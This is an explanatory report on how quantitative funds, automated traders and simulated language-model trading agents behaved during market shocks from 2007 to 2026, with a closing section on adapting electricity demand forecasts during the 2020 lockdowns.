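The *Wall Street Journal* suggested that the models had adapted by taking in new data and relying less on old data. That is possible, but the funds may instead have held fewer stocks or made bets that happened to suit the crash. Results varied widely, with double-digit gains at some funds and similar losses at others. A 20 percent gain at one fund adds almost 0.9 percentage points to a simple average of 23 funds. Some members of the index were ordinary quantitative firms that used a little AI, so the index's returns are weak evidence about any particular method.

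Some managers blamed long training histories for the failures of 2020. Michael Heldmann of Allianz Global Investors said that models trained on long histories had failed "pretty spectacularly", according to *Model misfires raise questions over training data*. This fits the theory that a long memory slows adaptation, but a short history might contain no crash. His remark also doesn't quantify how much worse the long-history models did.

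Anthony Ledford, chief scientist at Man Group's systematic trading unit, Man AHL, said that markets had been volatile but the inputs to the firm's machine learning models had stayed within the range of their training data (Cao, 2020, *AI and Big Data*). The firm's risk controls also cut positions as volatility rose. Checking the range of the inputs is useful, but it can't rule out a concept shift, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

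Man FRM, another unit of Man Group, which invests in other firms' hedge funds, described a concept shift that year. In a note reported by Hedgeweek (2020), it argued that a "Covid factor" had replaced the usual drivers of stock returns, such as momentum and value (how cheap a share is relative to the company's finances). Quantitative stock funds had lost money in the crash, in the summer and in November, when news of a successful vaccine abruptly reversed the year's winners and losers. Machine learning had not helped much, because a model needs examples to learn from and probably loses money while it collects them.

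Renaissance has given the clearest account of what went wrong. Its systems estimated how strongly its funds' holdings would move with the market and adjusted their hedges to match. They added market exposure in early January 2020 and reduced it later in the quarter. The firm told clients that its funds were under-hedged in the March collapse and then over-hedged in the rebound from April to June because its models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble.

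The returns reported in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results* show how much the second error mattered. Renaissance Institutional Equities, the firm's largest fund for outside investors, lost 14 percent in the first quarter, while the S&P 500 lost almost 20 percent. The fund ended the year down 19 percent, so it must have lost about another 6 percent from April to December, while the index gained 47 percent. The language-model agents in the backtests made much the same mistake.

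Other large quantitative funds had very different years. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reported these approximate returns for January to October:

| Fund | Return |
|---|---|
| Renaissance, long-biased | −20% |
| Renaissance, global equities | −25% |
| Renaissance, market-neutral | −27% |
| Two Sigma, absolute-return macro | −23% |
| Two Sigma, absolute-return | −3% |
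| D.E. Shaw, Composite | +15% |
| D.E. Shaw, Oculus | +23% |
| Average of 480 quantitative funds | −1% |

Renaissance's Medallion, the fund that gained 76 percent, trades mostly over short periods and is open only to current and former partners. The firm limits the fund's size because larger trades would move prices. A fund that trades faster gets evidence of a change sooner, which may explain part of the difference. Renaissance has never published enough about its models to establish whether it does.

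In a December letter, Renaissance told clients that, under its model, results this bad should turn up occasionally in a record as long as its own. This suggested that nothing fundamental had changed, but a rare event is hard to tell from a real change in the market. Without waiting to find out which it was, clients asked for at least $5 billion back between December 1 and early February.

### The sell-offs of 2026

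Quantitative funds have faced several sharp reversals in 2026. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026) reported in March that funds that follow trends in futures markets had their worst stretch in almost a year after the Iran war began. Heavy selling of AI-related stocks followed in July and October. The October losses came right after a month of near-record returns for systematic funds, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*.

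Outside China, average losses in October were modest. Many quantitative funds lost about 1 percent, less than funds run by human stock pickers, and Renaissance Institutional Equities gained 6 percent, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. A year earlier, Hedgeweek noted that the same fund had reportedly lost about 15 percent by October 10 as popular trades reversed. A fund's good performance in one crisis is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in the next.

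Funds designed to be independent of the market were not well protected. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral stock funds lost 2.48 percent, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87 percent. Many of these funds had similar positions in AI stocks and in momentum, which hedging against the market as a whole does not cover. According to Goldman Sachs figures in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026), stock pickers, systematic stock funds and multi-strategy funds each lost more than 0.8 percent on the same day three times in 2026, which had not happened from the pandemic to the end of 2025.

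Chinese quantitative funds lost far more. Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026) reports that an index of those that only buy stocks fell by 13.93 percent in October. But human stock pickers focused on China did badly too. Goldman Sachs estimated that they lost 11 percent, according to *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026).

Most of the Chinese funds' loss came from the market. Many of them promise to follow a stock index and beat it by choosing better among its companies, so the gap between fund and index shows how well their models chose. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg, reports that all six buy-only strategies tracked by the broker China Merchants Futures did worse than their indexes in October, by up to 4.4 percentage points. Market-neutral strategies,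 which use short positions to remove most of the market's effect, lost between 3 and 5 percent. Both results suggest that the models' choices lost the funds a few percentage points. Over the year to October, the buy-only strategies were still ahead of their indexes, one group by 18.5 points.

It isn't clear that the models should have changed in response to the losses. Chinese buy-only quantitative funds lost about 17 percent on average in July, but Hedgeweek reported that some of the patterns that had failed began to work again in August. A fund that abandoned its model at the end of July would have locked in its losses and missed the recovery, while one that kept its model lost money again in October.

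### Telling the three outcomes apart

A fund's returns show how much it lost and how long it took to recover, but they rarely show whether it failed gracefully. Suppose the market falls by 6 percent in each half of a month. A fund that is fully invested for the first half and then sells everything loses 6 percent. A fund that keeps half its money in stocks all month and never reacts loses about 6 percent. Their monthly returns are nearly the same, although only the first fund detected the change and used a fallback.

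An analyst could estimate from a fund's daily returns how its market exposure changed, but hedge funds seldom publish them, so most evidence of alarms and fallbacks comes from the managers. *Faith in the machine*, a 2020 commentary, reports that early in the pandemic some machine learning systems recommended cutting risk or even stopping trading. Managers have more reason to talk about such systems than about ones that gave no warning.

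It is easier to show that a strategy kept making outdated bets when its rule or positions are known. The unscaled momentum portfolio, for example, clearly kept betting against the hardest-hit stocks through the rebound. Renaissance's funds adapted too late in 2020, but outsiders know this only because the firm explained it to clients. From the annual returns alone, an analyst could not have distinguished late hedging from a bad choice of stocks.

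Returns are least useful for judging whether a fund amplified a decline, since a fund can lose heavily whether its own selling or other investors' selling pushes prices down. In August 2007, many quantitative stock funds lost money together within days, which suggests that they were selling similar holdings, but proving it requires data on their trades. After the losses of July 2026, some Chinese investors accused quantitative funds of speeding up the decline by dumping shares. *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall* (Wu, 2026) reports trading data showing that the funds had bought more than they sold.

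## Evidence on whether automated trading deepens shocks

Automated selling has probably made some market falls deeper. The best evidence comes from August 2007 and May 2010, when programs that followed fairly simple rules sold into markets with too few buyers. There is much less evidence on learned systems, mainly the turnover of three small funds and the results of a simulated market.

### How a fall leads to more selling

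Suppose a fund has 10 of its own money, called its equity, and borrows 70 to hold 80 of stocks. Its leverage is eight to one. If the stocks fall by 2 percent, they are worth 78.4. The fund still owes 70, so its equity drops to 8.4 and its leverage rises to 9.3 to one. To return to eight to one, it can hold only 67.2, so the 2 percent fall makes it sell 11.2, or 14 percent of its stocks.

For a fund that keeps its leverage at L, the rule is

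sale = (L − 1) × loss

At eight to one, the fund sells 7 for every 1 it loses. The sale may push prices down further, causing another loss and another sale. The total fall depends on the market's depth, which is how much selling it can absorb before the price moves. If a sale of 11.2 lowers the price by 1 percent, each round of selling is smaller than the last, and the original fall of 2 percent grows to about 3.6 percent. If the same sale lowers the price by 3 percent, the total fall is about 15.5 percent and the fund loses almost four fifths of its equity. One fund rarely moves a market this much, but many funds with similar holdings can.

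A fund with a volatility target may have to sell even if it has no debt and has lost no money. It follows the same rule as the scaled momentum strategies, so if volatility doubles, a fund with 100 in stocks has to cut its position to 50. The rule ignores the direction of price moves, so a run of large daily gains can trigger the same sale. If the selling makes prices swing more, measured volatility rises again and the fund sells more. A fund that estimates volatility over several weeks sells gradually, but it may still be selling after the worst days have passed. Funds with volatility targets buy back when volatility falls.

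### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several successful quantitative stock funds reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week, and a Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by August 8. The losses seemed concentrated in market-neutral funds.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested whether rapid selling by one large fund could explain the losses at quantitative funds that month. The fund might have sold to raise cash or reduce its debt. This would have moved the prices of stocks that similar funds held, causing losses that made those funds sell too. Khandani and Lo could not see any fund's positions, so they simulated portfolios that such funds might have held.

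They ranked the stocks in the S&P 1500 index by five measures that quantitative investors commonly used. Three compared a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price, and the other two measured momentum in its share price and its earnings. For each measure, a simulated portfolio bought the top tenth of stocks and sold short the bottom tenth. The three value portfolios declined steadily through July, while the two momentum portfolios gained.

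A decline like this can have ordinary causes, so Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. If funds were closing positions based on these measures, stocks at both ends of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in turnover between stocks, up from less than 5 percent before July.

The next test used records of about 805 million trades from July to September. Market makers take the other side of trades when people are in a hurry to buy or sell, and they profit when prices then bounce back. Khandani and Lo imitated them with a simple strategy. Every five minutes, it bought the 10% of stocks that had just fallen most and sold short the 10% that had risen most, then closed the positions five minutes later. The strategy loses money if prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may when someone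 spends hours selling a large portfolio. A daily version bought stocks that had lagged the average that day and sold short those that had beaten it.

In this table, the date for the daily strategy is the day on which it chose its positions:

| August 2007 | Five-minute strategy, average return per trade | Daily strategy, after one day | Daily strategy, after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 | +0.043% | −0.30% | +2.04% |
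| Monday 6 | −0.013% | −1.47% | +3.44% |
| Tuesday 7 | −0.011% | −2.88% | +4.52% |
| Wednesday 8 | −0.187% | −3.99% | +8.20% |
| Thursday 9 | −0.098% | +6.85% | +8.96% |
| Friday 10 | −0.044% | −1.46% | −1.49% |
| Monday 13 | −0.049% | +0.19% | +3.77% |
| Tuesday 14 | +0.054% | −0.95% | +0.56% |

The five-minute strategy traded about 76 times a day, so its average loss on August 8 adds up to about 13 percent for the day. It had been profitable in July and became profitable again on August 14.

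Khandani and Lo used intraday patterns to date a short wave of selling to August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to August 6, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The worst losses came on August 8 and 9, although most signs of funds closing their positions were no stronger then than earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo suspect that some market makers withdrew after losing money on August 6 and 7. Many of these were probably high-frequency hedge funds, which, unlike official market makers, had no duty to keep trading.

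Prices reversed sharply on August 10. By the close on August 13, all five portfolios were within 2 percent of their values on the morning of August 8. The rebound may have come too late for funds with a lot of debt. At eight-to-one leverage, the portfolio based on book value would have lost 24 percent from the morning of August 1 to the close on August 7, and the one based on price momentum would have lost about 31 percent on August 8 and 9. A fund that reduces its positions after such losses gains less when prices recover. In the earlier example, the fund that sold 11.2 has equity of 9.8 when prices return to their starting point, while a fund that sold nothing has 10.

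Khandani and Lo calculated the simulated returns, the trading volumes and the reversal from market data. They inferred the forced sale and the withdrawal of market makers, and they call these inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative". They can't say why the selling began. Losses on mortgage investments may have forced one large fund to sell its stocks, or several managers may have chosen to reduce risk without realizing how many others held the same positions. The reversal is good evidence of temporary selling pressure, because bad news about the companies would probably have moved prices for longer. It does not show who sold, or whether a learned policy made any of the decisions.

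### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, with much of the drop occurring within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators traced the start to one large investor, which used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders began rapidly trading contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

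Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, had better data than Khandani and Lo because they used regulatory records that identify the account behind every trade in these futures. They compared May 6 with the three days before it and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made the volatility worse. These traders did not change their usual way of trading while prices fell. They bought some of the contracts at first, but they normally hold only small positions for short periods, so they soon sold again. They also tended to trade in the direction of a price move during its first seconds, which added to the swings.

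A program can therefore help deepen a crash by trading as it does every day. The high-frequency traders' usual trading was harmless when enough other investors were ready to take over their positions within minutes, but on May 6 there were too few such investors.

The futures stopped falling soon after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to recover. Such a short pause could help because the main problem was a brief lack of buyers. It would help less after bad news that lowers what investors think shares are worth.

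### AI-driven funds in March 2020

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 examined exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose and weight their holdings. It found that three such funds traded a larger share of their portfolios during the turmoil of March 2020. The report presents this as some evidence that AI-driven trading could be procyclical, meaning it reinforces market moves.

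This evidence is very weak. Turnover includes purchases as well as sales, so a fund that replaced airline shares with supermarket shares would have high turnover without adding to the selling. The comparison covers only three funds and doesn't show whether similar funds without AI also traded more that month. AI-driven exchange-traded funds could also hardly have moved prices, because even four years later, in 2024, they managed less than $1 billion in total, under 0.003 percent of the value of the American stock market. The IMF also cites research that found that AI-powered mutual funds, a different group, traded less than funds with human managers.

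The IMF has somewhat better evidence on algorithmic trading in general. Many trading programs reduce their positions or shut down when volatility is high, especially if they receive price signals that are new to them. In American stock data, the placing and canceling of many orders, which is typical of high-frequency traders, becomes less common as expected volatility rises. This suggests that some of these traders withdraw under stress, as Khandani and Lo suspected the market makers did in 2007. Shutting down may be a safe way for a program to fail from its owner's point of view, but it removes a buyer from the market.

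### A simulated market of language-model agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested whether language-model agents could deepen a crash. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares of a stock after various price changes. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded because of a price change alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had fallen 6 percent in five minutes, to 3 percent below what it had paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

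Wang and Saxena then created hundreds of simple agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as one of the models. The agents traded a single stock, whose true value stayed at $100, for a simulated hour. A sale of 1,000 shares lowered the price by 40 cents in calm conditions and by up to $2 in volatile ones. Other traders knew the true value and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below it. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, but the agents did not all decide at the same moment. When an agent sold, it sold its whole position in a single order.

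An outside seller then caused a shock. In one version it sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and in the other 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale alone produced a fall about as deep as that of 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs:

| | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 GPT-5.6 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
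| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with hard limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with an automatic freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Ordinary code outside the language model enforced the hard limits. An agent could not hold more than 300 shares, and it had to stop trading once it had lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. After an unusually sharp fall within one minute, the automatic freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes without waiting for a model to respond.

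The DeepSeek agents hurt their own investors too. In the larger crash, they sold 66 percent of their shares at prices at least 5 percent below the true value. Their investors ended the hour 6.9 percent behind someone who had held the stock.

The size of these effects depends on the assumptions about depth and timing. The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, a large holding for one stock and more than half of what the outside seller sells in the larger shock. Wang and Saxena compare the market's depth to that of a thinly traded share. When they doubled the number of traders who knew the true value, the larger sale lowered the price by 4.6 percent without agents and 8.6 percent with them. In this deeper market, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 2.2 percent, even with 400 DeepSeek agents.

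The larger crash deepened to 35.9 percent when agents decided every minute instead of every four, because more of them sold while the price was still falling. Noticing a change early helps a single fund, but here hundreds of similar agents reacting early made the change much bigger. Spreading out the sales reduced the fall to 13.3 percent when each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, and to 11.2 percent when each agent split its sale into four orders.

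The choice of model also matters a great deal, since one of the three, Luna, had no effect. But that result depended on Luna's instructions. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, including a momentum trader, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger crash from 9.2 to 12.7 percent.

The simulation shows that language-model agents can amplify a crash, but not how often they would in a real market. Real buyers do not know a stock's true value, so they may hesitate longer than the simulated ones. But real agents may also follow more varied instructions and hold many different stocks. According to figures cited by Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. Whether 400 of them could move a stock depends on how much of it they own and how similarly they act.

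### Stopping trades and forcing sales

A limit that stops an agent from trading has a very different effect from one that makes it sell. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells a position automatically when its loss reaches a set level. With the same 3 percent threshold as the hard limits, it caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales triggered the next ones. The automatic freeze did not prevent this, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

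American exchanges pause trading in large stocks when prices move sharply. The simulated version kept the price within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes and stopped trading for five minutes if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The rule reduced the larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. It worked less well than limits on the agents, partly because the agents' sell orders remained pending until trading resumed.

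The automatic freeze can also trigger unnecessarily in calm markets. It occurred an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5. Reducing false alarms usually makes alarms slower, but here the less sensitive threshold still limited the crashes well.

A freeze could also trap investors in a stock that has really lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value. With the freeze and the hard limits together, the price ended within 0.1 percent of that value.

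These results make stopping look safer than it may be in practice. In the crashes caused by an outside seller, the price always returns to $100, so an agent that keeps its shares always recovers. In 2008, prices stayed low for many months. The simulated agents also have no debt. A fund whose lender demands repayment has to sell, so a rule to stop trading will not help it. A limit on borrowing is more useful for such a fund, but it has to be in place before prices fall.

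The law already requires some of these controls. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and algorithmic traders in the European Union must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published language-model trading systems and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. All seven are research prototypes that cannot place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account would have to add the limits.

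### Estimated selling in October and November 2026

Funds with volatility targets held unusually large amounts of stock just before the sell-off in AI shares. HedgeCo.Net's *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026) reported on October 1 that a typical fund with a 10 percent target had about 88 percent of its money in stocks. Barclays estimated that a mildly bearish scenario could cut this share to below 40 percent and cause more than $100 billion of sales. Under the formula for a volatility target, a fund with a 10 percent target would hold 88 percent in stocks when volatility is 11.4 percent and 40 percent when it is 25 percent.

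By late November, these funds had sold an estimated $400 billion of stocks since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Goldman Sachs estimated that trend-following funds had also sold about $57 billion in a month and had moved to a net bet against American stocks, according to BigGo Finance's *Goldman Sachs Panic Index Hits 9 Out of 10* (2026). A few days later, Goldman expected them to sell another $68 billion over five trading days. Hedge funds in general had cut their leverage to a five-year low, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*.

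These are rough estimates, and the $400 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Banks had estimated the total assets of volatility-control funds at $300 billion to $500 billion, and Nomura estimated only about $250 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees $47.4 Billion in U.S. Stock Buying If Volatility Eases* (2026). Even if the funds had $500 billion and cut stocks from 88 to 40 percent of their assets, they would sell only $240 billion. The $400 billion figure may cover a wider group of funds, include positions bought with borrowed money, or count stocks that funds sold, bought back and sold again. Banks can't see all the funds' trades, so they usually calculate such figures by modeling how the funds' rules should respond.

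Accurate totals would still not establish how much the selling deepened the fall. Investors were also worried about AI companies' valuations and trade tensions, and prices might have fallen almost as far without the funds' selling. A quick rebound once the funds stopped selling would be evidence of temporary pressure, as in 2007, but it would be harder to interpret this time because the same rules make the funds buy when markets calm. Nomura expected them to buy up to $47.4 billion of American stocks in the month from December 2 if volatility eased.

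### Programs that buy in a crash

Some automated strategies do the opposite and buy what others are desperate to sell. The stock-selection models that did so well in 2008 relied partly on such purchases, and Chinese quantitative funds bought more than they sold in July 2026. These strategies supply liquidity, which makes a fall shallower, and profit if prices recover. The simulated daily strategy would have gained about 8 or 9 percent in five days on the positions it chose on August 8 and 9, 2007.

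Competition among such strategies seems to have made markets more liquid in normal times. Khandani and Lo found that the profits of the daily strategy declined between 1995 and 2007, and that trades moved prices less in the years before August 2007. The IMF reports that sudden jumps in the prices of individual American stocks have become rarer since 2007, which may be partly due to algorithmic trading. It also says that future AI systems might keep trading in conditions that make today's programs shut down.

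But a contrarian strategy needs enough money to survive until prices recover. The positions the simulated strategy chose on August 7 lost 4.5 percent over the next two days, but by the end of the fifth day they had gained about that much overall. Those returns assume leverage of two to one, counting both purchases and short sales. Khandani and Lo report that real funds often used between four and ten to one. At eight to one, the two-day loss would have been 18 percent, enough to make many managers or lenders close the positions. The fund would then have added to the selling just before prices recovered. So contrarian programs probably steady prices in most falls, but those with a lot of debt can't be relied on to do so in the worst ones.

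### Why many careful funds can harm a market

A fund that sells shares to reduce its risk passes that risk to a buyer. One fund can do this, but funds can't all do it at once unless enough other investors are willing to hold more shares. Under Wang's formula for trading costs, a sale that makes up 1 percent of the day's volume costs a fund about 0.5 percent when volatility is 5 percent a day. If 50 such funds sell on the same day, their sales make up half of the volume and each fund's cost rises to about 3.5 percent.

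A fund that doesn't sell still loses money when the other 49 do. Its losses may then exceed its own limits and force it to sell at a lower price. Each fund therefore has a good reason to sell early, even if they would all do better by waiting. Volatility scaling looked excellent in tests of a single momentum strategy, but those tests did not measure what would happen if a large part of the market used the same rule.

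Funds that sell at the same time do not always do harm. If a company's prospects have really worsened, its share price should fall, and quick selling speeds that up. The selling does harm when funds sell because of their debts or risk rules and push prices below what the shares are worth. The harm is smaller when funds use different signals, act at different times, and begin with less debt. By the leverage formula, a fund with two-to-one leverage has to sell $1 of assets for every $1 it loses, compared with $7 at eight to one.

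## Forecasting systems during the pandemic

Electricity demand forecasts show how learned policies respond to an abrupt change they did not cause, because a forecast of tomorrow's demand hardly affects that demand. A fund, by contrast, can push prices down by selling. Actual demand is also known within a day or so, so researchers can distinguish between models that failed to predict a change and models that failed to adjust after it. Almost no model predicted the abrupt changes of 2020, but some adjusted within days.

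### French electricity demand

Électricité de France, the country's main supplier, forecasts demand mostly with generalized additive models. A model of this type adds up separate effects:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error

Each x is an input, such as the temperature, the time of year or the demand a week earlier. Each f is a smooth curve fitted to past data, so the model can learn that an extra degree of cold affects demand more in winter than on a mild day. Obst and colleagues built 48 models, one for each half hour of the day, and trained them on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

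The frozen models overpredicted during the lockdown partly because they had learned that demand normally jumps between Sunday and Monday, so on Mondays they raised their forecasts well above the previous day's figure. Under lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday and the jump disappeared. When the researchers adjusted the model to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays.

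A few days of new data are too few to refit every curve. The researchers therefore kept the curves and let only a multiplier on each one change, which left about ten numbers to estimate. They assumed that these multipliers, θ, drift at random:

demandₜ = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + random change

The Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960, tracks multipliers of this kind. After each observation it corrects them in proportion to the latest forecast error:

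new θ = old θ + K × (actual demand − forecast)

K = P f(x) / (f(x)ᵀ P f(x) + σ²)

P is the filter's uncertainty about the multipliers, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Each observation reduces P, and the filter then adds Q, the variance of the assumed random changes. If Q is zero, P keeps shrinking and the filter almost stops learning.

Suppose the model has only one multiplier, for the average level, and σ² is 1. If P is 0.05, the filter corrects its estimate by about 5 percent of each error. The researchers could tell the filter about the break by adding a large amount to P on that date. If they add 1, the correction jumps to 51 percent, then falls to 34 and 25 percent over the next two days. After three days the filter has absorbed 76 percent of a shift in level, compared with 13 percent if nobody had told it. (These figures leave out Q.)

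The average percentage errors were:

| | September 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter with Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter not told of the break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter told its date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

The second row shows that updating after every observation does not guarantee adaptation. With Q at zero, the filter gave years of old data the same weight as new data, and its error in the first month was almost the same as the frozen model's. The frozen model's forecasts also improved after mid-April, although the model itself did not change, so part of every method's recovery came from demand moving back towards normal.

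An operator could have supplied the date of the break, because the government announced the lockdown. However, the test used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which made the results for all the methods slightly better than they would have been in real use.

### What Italy and Saturdays added

Even the filter that was given the lockdown date improved little on the frozen model at first, because it had no lockdown data to learn from. On March 16 and 17, its root-mean-square error was 2,674 megawatts (MW), 11 percent below the frozen model's 3,005 MW. Over the whole first month, its error was 36 percent below the frozen model's.

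The clearest case in the French data of anticipating the lockdown's effect used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar model to Italian demand and measured how its coefficients changed as the lockdown began. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model. The adjusted model's error on the first two days was 1,984 MW, a third lower than the frozen model's.

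The benefit was brief because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, which made the borrowed corrections misleading. From mid-April the corrected model's average error was 6.09 percent, almost twice that of the frozen model. Updating the coefficients on French data as well reduced the error to 1.72 percent. But over the first month, the updated model had about the same error with the Italian corrections (2.81 percent) as without them (2.78 percent).

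The researchers also tried forecasting each day as if it were a Saturday. In the first month, the average error was 6.09 percent, the highest of any method they tested. They then combined all the forecasts, using an algorithm that continually shifts weight towards those that would have improved the combination. Including the Saturday forecast cut the combination's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

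The poor Saturday forecast helped the combination because it predicted too little demand, while most of the other models predicted too much. If demand is 50 gigawatts and two forecasts are 52 and 47, an average that gives the first a weight of 60 percent is exactly right. Without the Saturday forecast, the combination did worse in the first month than the best single filter, because averaging forecasts that are all too high cannot remove their shared error. After mid-April, the other models had lost most of their bias, and including the Saturday forecast raised the combination's error slightly, from 1.44 to 1.49 percent.

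### A competition on demand after the first lockdowns

The French tests replayed the lockdown after the fact. In early 2021 Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues ran an international competition in which teams submitted a forecast every day before they saw the outcome (*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, 2022). The organizers gave the teams almost four years of hourly demand and weather data from an unnamed city. Each day the teams received new data up to 8 a.m. and forecast every hour of the following day. The test covered the 30 days from January 18 to February 16, 2021, and the organizers released the data one day at a time in March and April. Twenty teams finished.

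The winners, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude, had an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1 percent of the city's average demand. Farrokhabadi's leaderboard in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists Hongqiao Peng second with 11.85 MW and Florian Ziel third with 11.89 MW. A simple benchmark, which repeated the demand of the latest complete weekday, Saturday or Sunday, had an error of 15.52 MW, and only nine teams clearly beat it.

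The winners had both worked on the French study. As de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, explain, they trained four types of model on data from before 2020 and adapted each with Kalman filters. In the neural network, they let the filter change only the last layer. These were the errors over the 30 days, in MW:

| | Recent demand only | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
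|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Break in March 2020, constant weights otherwise | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Gradual change, speed set on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradual change, speed set on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Speed of change learned continuously | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

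The best filter halved the linear model's error. Freezing a model probably increased error more than the first row suggests, because every version, including the frozen one, had a small correction learned from the latest day's errors. Filters barely improved the model that used only recent demand, which was already adaptive but did not use weather data.

In France, knowing the date of the break helped both types of filter during the first twelve weeks. Ten months later, however, a filter that assumed no further change after March 2020 made the additive model perform worse than if it had been frozen, probably because such a filter gives data from the first lockdown as much weight as data from the most recent week. An operator who tells a policy about one break therefore still has to let it change afterwards.

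The best speed of adaptation was also hard to know in advance. The filters in the fifth row did best on average, but de Vilmarest and Goude report that the same setting was not the best on earlier data. A filter that estimates the speed itself did nearly as well, which is more useful to an operator who doesn't know what is coming. However, the researchers improved this filter after the competition, so its figures are not from live forecasts.

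Combining all the versions gave an error of 10.9 MW, slightly lower than that of the best single version. During the competition the two researchers kept changing their combination by hand. On February 8, for example, they dropped it for a day and used the model that had been most accurate over the previous week. If they had kept their original procedure, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. In hindsight, a month of results was a good basis for choosing among models, while a week or two was too short.

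In *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition*, Ziel (2022) trained models on eight windows of data, from 28 to 1,123 days long, and used an algorithm to weight their forecasts by recent accuracy. Models trained on short windows adapted quickly to new habits, while those trained on long windows retained annual patterns. He also tried neural networks and gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, but neither improved the combined forecast.

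The competition tested forecasting after the abrupt change more than forecasting during it, since all the teams had about ten months of data from after March 2020. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the methods would withstand another sudden change. The results also come from only one city over one month.

### Treating a temporary fall as permanent

Fast adaptation can itself cause errors in longer-range forecasts. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts demand in 24 European countries up to a year ahead. Its model tracks slow economic changes with a level that it updates weekly by exponential smoothing and then holds constant over the whole forecast period. In France the smoothing weight averaged 0.33, so the level absorbs about 96 percent of a lasting shift in eight weeks, roughly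 the length of the first French lockdown. The model therefore carried most of the fall in demand into its forecasts for the following year. Demand recovered soon after the restrictions ended, but the forecasts stayed too low for months. Renaissance's hedges had gone wrong in a similar way when the stock market rebounded.

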